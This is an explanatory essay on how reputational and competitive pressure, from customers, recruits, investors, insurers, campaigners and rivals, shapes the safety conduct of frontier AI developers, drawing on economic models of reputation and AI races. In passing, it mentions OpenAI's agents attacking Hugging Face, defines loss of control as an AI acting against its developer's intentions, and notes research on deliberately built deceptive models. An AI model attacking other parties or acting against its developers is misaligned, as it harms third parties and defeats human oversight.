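# Using competitive and reputational pressure to influence the conduct of AI developers

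## Who presses AI developers, and on what

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work, and Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, said OpenAI would do the same. Two months later OpenAI announced its programme, and AI safety researchers complained that it fell far short of Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

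No law obliged either company to act. In such cases, outsiders and rivals can change a company's conduct through reputational and competitive pressure, which affect what the company gains or loses from that conduct. Reputational pressure works by changing what customers, staff, investors, officials or the public believe about the company. Competitive pressure comes from what its rivals do or might do. The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the current limit of capability.

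Altman's promise looks like a matched commitment, one that a developer makes because a rival makes it too, or on condition that the rival does. It is hard to tell how much of it is due to Anthropic's example, because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and Altman said that slowing development had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

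Political economists use the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's conduct by acting on the company directly instead of through law. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) introduced the subject as conflict and its settlement without reliance on lawmaking or the courts. Campaigners often turn to private politics after failing to change the law. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, turned to car buyers when it could not get the Senate to raise fuel economy standards, an example from *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005). Private politics overlaps with ordinary politics, since a campaign can threaten to draw politicians' attention to a company.

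Much of the argument concerns safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties additional safeguards to capability and risk thresholds.

### The actors and what they hold

| Actor | What it can give | What it can withhold or impose |
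|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Subscriptions, usage, recommendation | Cancellation, a move to a rival product |
| Business customers | Large contracts | Contract conditions, a change of supplier |
| Governments as buyers | Large contracts, official standing | Minimum safety terms, exclusion from tenders |
| Staff and recruits | Scarce skills | Resignation, refusal of offers, public criticism |
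| Investors | Capital | Capital, votes, conditions on governance |
| Insurers | Cover, lower premiums | Refusal of cover, required safety practices |
| Raters | A favourable comparison | A poor grade |
| Campaigners | Praise, an end to the campaign | Protest, bad publicity, a call for a boycott |
| Rival companies | A matching promise, shared research | Lost customers and staff, an unflattering contrast |

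Boycotts, such as the one against ChatGPT, and published safety ratings are easy to place in this table. The table does not show how strong each form of pressure is, and the evidence on that is patchy.

There is some evidence that business customers can influence developers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews half a decade of empirical research, including several studies in which teams became more motivated to invest in responsible practice once customers showed concrete interest. This is encouraging, but frontier developers may not respond the way product teams elsewhere in the industry do. The review also points to companies that adopt ethical practices only where these suit their business incentives, so customers may get only the safeguards they ask about.

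Recruits have leverage because few people can do the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in it. This strong claim still needs testing, because he names neither the practices nor the companies in that passage and the story reflects well on his own firm. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) makes a weaker claim, that a better reputation for safety will "probably" make it easier to attract talent and customers.

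Investors may want to reward careful companies but be unable to identify them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample was small, and the survey measured opinions rather than investments.

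Insurers, by contrast, specialise in assessing risk. They can price each client's risk separately, monitor its behaviour, and refuse cover to a client that will not adopt certain practices. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that insurance could on balance make frontier AI safer, but only through something like a specialised insurer covering a few major developers for catastrophic risks. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless policymakers require developers to buy the cover. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer, though this last conclusion is unfavourable to the insurance market as it stands.

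Campaigners can withhold little from a company themselves, so they usually put pressure on others who can withhold more, such as its customers. When the Rainforest Action Network wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, it began with firms that sold or used the wood and had brands to protect, first the copy-shop chain Kinko's and then the home-improvement retailers Home Depot and Lowe's. According to Baron and Diermeier, Boise Cascade gave in once those buyers had committed to dropping old-growth products. Campaigners can use the same approach on an AI developer that earns its money from other businesses.

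### Three kinds of conduct

How much influence any of these actors has depends on the conduct they want to change. Buyers notice some of it themselves. If a model invents facts or a service leaks private conversations, the customer bears the loss and can leave. The textbook account of product safety, in which buyers pay less for a product they know to be unsafe and its maker loses reputation, fits these cases fairly well. Competition can even help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which several firms build products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Frontier developers are usually in the provider's position, and the provider may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of the improvement.

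Only experts can judge other conduct, such as how thoroughly a company tests a model before release or how well it guards the model against theft. The difficulty is observability, meaning how likely outsiders are to learn what was done and which company did it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that without some shared assessment, safety practices remain difficult to compare across companies.

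OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, made much the same promise of embedded evaluators. Its value depends on details that chatbot users don't see, and it took specialists to find where each company fell short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic's version raises a different doubt, because its first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and which Anthropic will pay directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that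 embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Some conduct mainly affects third parties. The gravest cases are catastrophic misuse, as when someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon, and loss of control, when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. Economists expect market incentives to be weakest here, partly because most victims are not customers and so have no purchase to withhold. The harms may also be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in prevention under these conditions. Finally, buyers usually learn about safety by watching products fail, which is too late when the failure is irreversible.

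A company also cannot lose more than it has. For example, if a firm worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected cost to society is $10 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $3 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the firm. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the damage it causes. Caution also has an immediate disadvantage, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

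Published research partly fits this account. Delaney and colleagues sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. One was about deliberately built examples of deceptive or otherwise misaligned models, and none were about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. But 19 were about interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, and sales are a less obvious motive for that work. The count excludes unpublished work, and Delaney and colleagues set aside the personal values of founders and staff, which may account for some of the difference.

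### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Weak incentives would be a problem even for a company with no competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that competition can weaken them further. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that spends less on safety in order to move faster improves its own position and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety effort for fear of losing to rivals that cut more. The companies end up roughly where they would have been if nobody had cut, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

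Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on assumptions. They assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, though in many markets late entrants do better. They also assume that companies would prefer to be safer than the race allows. Drug companies also gain from speed but do not race to the bottom on safety, and Askell and colleagues say this is because regulation, liability and customers already penalize them for their failures.

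They then ask what would make cooperation rational for a company facing one rival. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival developing responsibly. Its payoff is *a* if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. Responsible development pays when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Five factors favouring cooperation follow from the formula:

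- High trust: a larger *p*.
- Shared upside: a larger *a*, the value of everyone being careful.
- Low exposure: a larger *b*, so that being careful alone costs less.
- Low advantage: a smaller *c*, so that exploiting a careful rival gains less.
- Shared downside: a smaller *d*, so that a world in which everyone cuts corners is worse for the companies too.

Outsiders can act on all five. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 8, *b* = 2, *c* = 10 and *d* = 4. Both companies prefer mutual care, at 8, to mutual corner-cutting, at 4, yet each gains 2 by cutting corners, whatever the other does. If customers and recruits impose a penalty of 3 on a company that looks worse than its rival, *c* falls to 7, and a company does better by taking care if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. With less trust, both may still cut corners, because neither then looks worse than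 the other and the penalty doesn't apply. If the same penalty falls on any company that cuts corners, *d* also falls, to 1, and taking care is the better choice at every level of trust.

Real cases are more complicated than two companies with two options. Companies can be more or less careful, can neglect safety without meaning to, and often cannot tell whether a rival has kept its word. But they deal with each other repeatedly, and the chance to reward or retaliate later makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single round. Askell and colleagues also looked at self-regulation in other industries. The US nuclear industry's body for inspecting its own plants has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

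### Two senses of "strategic competitors"

Treating AI companies as strategic competitors can mean using their rivalry to improve safety. Advocates of this approach hope for a race to the top, in which one developer's better practice makes the others look worse and so leads them to put more effort into safety. Anthropic has publicly adopted this rationale, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the aim as making AI companies compete on safety. Campaigners used the same mechanism long before. They single out one firm, partly because motorists can avoid one brand of petrol far more easily than petrol altogether, and the firm's competitors may change their practices early to avoid being next. The firm that gives in can become an ally, since it is now at a disadvantage to rivals that have not changed. After Citigroup conceded to the Rainforest Action Network over its lending,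 its chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to follow. Anthropic had a similar interest in September 2026 when it called on governments to make other frontier companies match its commitment on evaluators, though it may also have had other motives.

The phrase can also mean treating each company as an opponent that will adapt to the pressure. Baron and Diermeier model a campaign as a demand for a specific change, with a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The target can change its practices early, build a reputation that discourages campaigners from choosing it, or fight the campaign. It can also try to reduce activism by eroding public support for the campaigners or raising their costs.

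A company can adapt more quietly by choosing which promise to be judged on. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed by several AI companies in September. It did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi pointed out the omission and read the programme as a retreat from that stronger promise, while considering it worth having and its four assessors credible. If the original demand had named the records that evaluators could read and the staff they could question, OpenAI would have found it harder to substitute one promise for the other.

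## When a good reputation is worth more than cutting a corner

A developer that promises thorough testing, or wide access for evaluators, can deliver less and hope nobody notices. Sellers in ordinary trade face the same temptation, since they can charge for a good product and supply a bad one. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep its word if no court can force it to. They were concerned with qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. The managers in their model want only money and don't value honesty for its own sake.

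### Why honesty has to pay

Klein and Leffler assume conditions that favour buyers, in which everyone knows which firm made each product, and if a firm cheats one customer, all customers hear of it and stop buying. But if competition has driven the price of a good product down to the cost of making it, every firm still cheats, because it has no future profit to lose when customers leave and can make a one-off gain by cheating. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality, so no firm supplies it.

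The remedy is a price above cost, which gives the firm an income that lasts only while customers trust it. The firm stays honest if that income is worth more than the gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the margin to "protection money". The margin attracts competitors, but they cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers take a lower price as a sign that the seller would gain by cheating. Firms compete instead by spending on things like signs and advertising, which work like collateral because they become worthless if the firm loses its good name.

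In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), an early version of his 1983 article, Shapiro calculated how large the margin must be. Suppose a basic product costs 100 to make, a careful version costs 110, and the interest rate is 10% per period. If buyers always discover poor quality after one period, a price of 111 keeps the seller honest. If they have only a 50% chance of discovering it each period, the price must be 112, and with a 5% chance it must be 130. Buyers then pay 30 extra for care that costs 10, and some of them will prefer the basic product. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that is hard to detect even after purchase.

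A frontier developer gains more than higher prices from being trusted, since recruits and officials, as well as customers, may favour it. A new company without a reputation has no such advantages to lose.

### The condition, step by step

Suppose that a developer gains *P* each year while outsiders trust it, and that a safe practice costs it *c* a year. It values money a year from now at a fraction *d* of money today, so a patient developer has a *d* close to 1. If it drops the practice, outsiders find out with probability *q* each year, and it then loses *P* for good. (*c* and *d* have different meanings here from those in the earlier formula for cooperation.)

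A developer that keeps the practice earns *P* − *c* every year. Adding up all the years, each discounted, gives

(*P* − *c*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = (*P* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

A developer that drops it saves *c* and collects the full *P* this year. It still has its reputation next year with probability 1 − *q*, the year after with probability (1 − *q*)², and so on, which makes its prospects worth

*P*/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

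Keeping the practice pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives

*c* ≤ *P* · *dq*/(1 − *d* + *dq*).

The right-hand side is the most a safe practice can cost while reputation alone still makes it worth keeping. The table gives this limit for *P* = 10. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *P* or *q* for an AI company in this way.

| | Outsiders detect a lapse with probability 0.5 a year | Outsiders detect a lapse with probability 0.05 a year |
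|---|---|---|
| Patient developer (*d* = 0.9) | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Impatient developer (*d* = 0.5) | 3.3 | 0.5 |

If a practice costs 5 a year, keeping it is worth 50 in total to the patient developer. Dropping it is worth about 18 if the yearly chance of detection is one in two, so the developer keeps it. If the chance is one in twenty, dropping it is worth about 69, so the same developer, with the same motives, abandons it.

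The formula doesn't account for how much damage skipping a precaution could cause. A developer that skips one loses at most its premium, whether the result is an embarrassing chatbot or a catastrophe.

### Sincere companies and their imitators

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers know that the firm cares only about money. Outsiders can rarely be so sure about an AI company. Some developers may be willing to lose money for safety, while others may only say they are, and the two may behave alike for years. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that even slight doubt of this kind can change behaviour a great deal.

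Their example is a chain store that faces a potential competitor in one town after another. The chain does best if the competitor stays out, but once one has entered, a price war costs the chain more than giving way. If everyone knows this, and knows how many towns there are, the chain cannot deter anyone. It will give way in the last town because there are no later competitors to deter. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore gains it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

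If competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, even an ordinary chain has reason to fight early on, because a single retreat would prove that it is ordinary and encourage every competitor to enter. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain.

Much of the reasoning carries over if we replace the chain that enjoys fighting with a developer that sincerely values safety. A developer that doesn't care about safety has a reason to imitate one that does, because one visible lapse would reveal that it doesn't care. Outsiders can therefore get good conduct without first working out which developers are sincere.

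But the ordinary chain begins to give way as the end approaches, or at the first challenge if it discounts the future heavily enough. So a company's clean record on many small decisions is weak evidence of what it will do when the stakes are high and it expects few decisions to follow. The competitors in Kreps and Wilson's model also see every earlier move, while most people see far less of what an AI company does.

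Reputation can also make a company harder to influence. Kreps and Wilson analyse a second version of their model, in which neither side knows how tough the other is. Both may keep up a damaging fight because the first to yield reveals its weakness. A developer might resist a campaign that it could end with a small concession, for fear of encouraging others.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

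Customers can't see much of the conduct at issue. A developer can use a new model for its own research before selling it, or never sell it at all, and buyers then have no product by which to judge its precautions. Unless staff speak up or evaluators have access, *q* may be close to zero. Public ratings are one attempt to raise it, but companies can also lower it by limiting what staff may disclose. The incentive to hide a lapse grows with the value of a company's reputation, so a developer that markets itself as cautious, as Anthropic does, has more reason than one that doesn't both to avoid cutting corners and to conceal any it cuts.

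When something visibly goes wrong, outsiders still have to trace it to the right company and then to the practice that company dropped. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year of a visible failure, a 50% chance that investigators identify the developer responsible, and a 20% chance that they connect the failure to the dropped practice. The chance of all three is 5%, which moves a patient developer from the first column of the table to the second. Tracing could be even harder if an attacker used several companies' models, or a model that someone else had modified.

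Delay weakens the incentive further. If evidence of a lapse takes *n* years to come out instead of one, the limit in the table is multiplied by *d* raised to the power *n* − 1. With a delay of five years, the limit falls from 8.2 to 5.4 for the patient developer, and from 0.5 to 0.03 for the impatient one with a low chance of detection. Shapiro's later article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), argues more generally that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a lag.

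Reputation is even less effective at encouraging precautions against rare disasters. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) found that good firms can prosper even when customers judge quality poorly, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. This effect depends on many small experiences adding up. But a chatbot whose developer guards against biological weapons may seem the same to users as one whose developer does not, until a disaster happens. If an accident with a 1% yearly chance is the only way to discover that the precaution is missing, a patient developer will pay no more than about 0.8 for the precaution.

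Some customers also stay or come back, although the formula assumes they all leave for good. They may like the product, depend on it, or forget the scandal. If a developer caught cutting a corner keeps half its premium, every figure in the table halves. A company with loyal customers may therefore lose less from a scandal than its fame suggests.

A developer may also expect to stop needing anyone's trust, for instance because it believes it will soon gain a decisive lead over its rivals. Klein and Leffler show that trust fails from the start if everyone knows the last period in which a firm will trade. The firm will cheat in that period, so buyers won't pay for quality then, which removes the firm's reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows the date, trust can survive, but it is weaker. If an otherwise patient developer sees a 44% chance each year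 that its reputation will stop mattering, its effective *d* drops from 0.9 to about 0.5, and it behaves like the impatient developer in the table. We don't know how many people running AI companies think this way, and that probably matters more than most of the other open questions here.

Expected growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting rising demand needs a smaller margin to stay honest, because it has more future income at stake. If both the premium and the cost of the safe practice grow by 5% a year, the limit for a patient developer that is unlikely to be caught rises from 3.1 to 4.6. A fast-growing AI company may therefore have a strong interest in protecting its reputation, provided it expects to keep needing customers.

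The law can make reputation more effective. In Shapiro's model, a higher legal minimum for quality reduces the margin needed to keep a seller honest, because a cheat has less quality to cut. Suppose a safe practice costs 5 a year, but reputation can support a cost of only 3.1. If regulators enforce the part that costs 2, reputation can support the remaining 3. MacLeod, who reviewed later research on promises that contracts cannot fully specify, likewise found that how well repeat purchase works depends heavily on the good, and that better law can often improve results.

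### When one company's accident damages the rest

If the public can't tell AI companies apart, it may blame all of them for what one has done. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) studies groups in which outsiders observe individual members only imperfectly, and so judge each member partly by the group's record.

In his model some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of trust. In the simplest version, an opportunist in a trusting group stays honest when

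*G* < *x* · *d* · (*B* − *b*).

Here *G* is the gain from cheating once, *x* is the chance that a later partner learns of it, and *B* − *b* is the extra benefit a trusted member gets. The discount factor *d* also accounts for the chance that the member leaves the group.

In a suspicious group, this incentive disappears. Partners assume that a clean record only means they haven't heard about the cheating, so they withhold trust from everyone. Opportunists then have no good reputation to protect, so they cheat, which confirms the suspicion. Tirole shows that trust and suspicion can each sustain themselves under the same conditions.

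A single bad episode can permanently turn trust in a group into suspicion. Newcomers inherit the distrust that earlier members earned, find that honesty isn't worthwhile, and start cheating too. A short crackdown may not reverse this, although Tirole presents the result as an example, not a general law. It also only partly fits frontier AI, because his groups are large and their members largely anonymous, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, most of them under well-known names.

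The earlier formula can include this spillover. Let *e* be the yearly chance that a careful developer loses its premium through somebody else's failure, and let *q* now be the chance that a careless developer loses it for any reason. The limit becomes

*P* · *d*(*q* − *e*)/(1 − *d* + *dq*).

With *P* = 10, *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, the limit was 8.2, but it falls to 4.9 if *e* is 0.2. A developer has less reason to behave well if it expects to share the blame however it behaves.

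Shared blame also gives developers a reason to watch each other. Five patient developers might each have a premium of 10 and pay 4 a year for a safe practice. If one skips the practice for a year, the chance of an accident that ruins all five reputations rises by five percentage points. The developer that skips it saves 4 and expects to lose 2.7, so it skips. The other four together expect to lose 10.8, so they would gain by spending anything less than that to prevent this, perhaps through inspections or shared standards.

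But each rival also wants another to do the policing, which is the same problem the group faced with the safe practice. If policing costs 3, no rival will do it alone, because its own share of the benefit is only 2.7.

An accident at one developer may benefit its rivals if frightened customers move to them. This is more likely when the public can see which companies were more careful. Making developers' conduct easier to observe therefore gives each one more reason to behave well, but less reason to help prevent accidents at other companies.

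Public outcry over the deadly 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, led chemical industry leaders to conclude that the whole industry had to improve, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The industry's American trade association started Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to follow codes of conduct. Nash, who studied such codes across American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

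In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one US chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed a self-regulatory body. This supports the idea that firms share a reputation and can protect it together. It does not establish that their plants became safer, since the body could have reduced the harm to other firms just by reassuring people.

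Other research on Responsible Care gives some reason for that suspicion. Michael Lenox of Duke University compared 1,500 chemical companies, allowing for plant size and type of product, and found that the programme's members cut pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). After studying the programme, he and Andrew King concluded in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

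If members gained public confidence without cleaning up faster, the scheme looks a good deal like safety-washing, which improves the appearance of safety without improving conduct. But members' slower progress could also partly reflect who joined. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection among the problems of such schemes, meaning that the companies with the most to hide may be the keenest to join. The pollution results also may not carry over to accidents, which companies had their own financial reasons to prevent. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) puts the cost of accidents to the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

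It is also hard to separate companies' concern for their reputations from the threat of law. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that the chemical industry drew up Responsible Care around the time Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act, and that the two sets of rules had much in common. Companies may have been trying to shape or forestall legislation as much as to protect their reputations.

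An AI industry scheme would need a way to find and punish members that cheat. According to the Tuck School article, third parties often check compliance in the more successful programmes. Punishment is harder. In Tirole's account of a car maker, customers judge the company as a whole, and workers take care because the company can dismiss them. A trade association can also expel a member, but an expelled AI developer would keep its models and most of its customers. It would also keep many of the benefits of the association's work, which, as Nash observes, companies can enjoy without joining.

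## What competition between developers does to safety

A developer with a reputation to protect may still cut corners if caution would let a rival get ahead. Economists and AI researchers have built several formal models of such races. In most of them, competition can give developers an incentive to be careless, but the models differ on whether additional competitors make the problem worse. They also differ greatly in how much outside pressure would be needed to counter that incentive.

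### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. If it fails, it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

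Suppose that no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. But its AI also becomes more likely to fail, which costs the team something if it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

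safety = μ/(*e* · *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals reduce safety because a team pays for its own carelessness only when it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often.

Knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but a close second forces it to sacrifice safety to stay ahead. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so when *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, the less capable ones take larger risks. The table gives the overall chance of disaster for μ = 2 and *e* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

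| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger except when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

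The harmful information in this model is about capability. The result therefore suggests that telling close rivals how close they are can do harm, but it is not a reason to avoid publishing how a developer tests its models. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### The cost of caution in each round

Real developers earn money long before any race ends. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, allow for this by having two companies compete over many rounds. In each round a company chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs *c* and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe development costs nothing extra and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. The companies share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speeds. (Several letters change meaning again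 here.)

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a company's payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1.0 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2.0 |

Unsafe development pays better whatever the rival does. To find out how much better, subtract the top row from the bottom row. Both columns give the same answer:

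*c* + *b*(*s* − 1)/(2(*s* + 1)) = 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

By choosing to be unsafe, the company saves 1.0 in costs and gains 0.4 in market share. A reward for safety or a penalty for being unsafe would reverse that choice if it exceeded 1.4 per round.

This target is demanding, because an unsafe company with a safe rival earns 2.4, and customers, staff and investors would together have to take away more than half of that. The penalty needed depends heavily on the cost of caution, *c*. If *c* were 0.1 instead of 1, a penalty of just over 0.5 would be enough. Both figures apply only if outsiders notice every unsafe round. If they notice only one in twenty and *c* is 1, the penalty has to exceed 28 each time they do.

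Oddly, two unsafe companies in the table also earn more than two safe ones. In the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described, all the companies would prefer mutual caution. In the table, they don't share that preference until we add the risk of disaster.

### When the prize dwarfs the market

In the full model, the race ends when a company achieves supremacy in some field of AI and collects a prize, *B*. Safe companies take *W* rounds on average to get there. An unsafe company needs only *W*/*s* rounds, so Han and colleagues credit it with *sB*/*W* per round. But it loses everything, including its earlier income, with probability *r*. The average payoffs per round become:

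| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | *B*/(2*W*) + 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | (1 − *r*)(1.5*B*/*W* + 2.4) | (1 − *r*)(0.75*B*/*W* + 2.0) |

Ignoring the risk of disaster, unsafe development now pays *B*/*W* + 1.4 more than safe development against a safe rival. If the prize is worth 100 per round, a reward for safety would have to exceed 101.4 per round to offset this, in a market worth 4. Even with a 40% risk of disaster, the reward would have to exceed 45.6 to make safe development the better choice whatever the rival does.

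Customers can't provide incentives that large. Even if every customer left an unsafe developer for its safe rival, the unsafe developer would still come out ahead as long as the prize was worth more than 1 per round, or 2.5 per round if the risk of disaster were 40%. Both figures are below the value of the market.

Companies act on the prize they expect, which may differ from the prize they would actually get. The first table fits a developer that expects to earn its income from sales for many years, and the second fits one that expects to win a decisive advantage soon.

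Han and colleagues find that when the prize is large and *s* = 1.5, companies that imitate their more successful competitors settle on safe development only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they settle on unsafe development, although they would all do better if everyone were safe. Below 33%, unsafe development is better even for the companies as a group. Counting harm to anyone else would lower the 33% threshold.

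Han and colleagues considered companies that start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. This strategy often sustains cooperation when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, but it made no difference to the outcome in this model. An unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round, and copying it afterwards doesn't win back the lead.

### Whether more rivals make things worse

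*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

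Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, reported in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This could explain why some leaders of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars in the technology. Common rules would free them from having to keep up with each other.

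A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how loosely to restrain their technology. Looser restraints improve a player's odds of winning a prize, but the loosest restraints any player chooses determine the chance of a catastrophe that hits everyone.

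A player with tighter restraints than its loosest rival can relax them to match, which improves its odds of winning without adding to the danger. As a result, all players end up equally reckless, even if some care much more than others about avoiding catastrophe. The player that values winning most determines which levels of restraint can last. The lowest level can always last, because no player gains by holding back alone.

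For the least dangerous level that can last, Polborn gives a worked example in which the probability of catastrophe is

1/(1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*)/((*N* − 1)απ)).

Here *N* is the number of players, π is the value of the prize to the most reckless player relative to a catastrophe loss of 1, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the player with the loosest restraints. If π = 0.1 and α = 30, the probability is 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. If α = 3 and π is unchanged, it is 6.7%, 4.5% and 2.6% for the same numbers of players. A developer with no competitors would take no risk.

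Two players are the worst case because, with more players, relaxing safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the player that causes it. This result holds only if the most reckless player values winning no more than avoiding catastrophe. It also assumes that adding players doesn't change how eager the most reckless one is to win. A newcomer more eager to win than anyone already in the race could make everyone more reckless.

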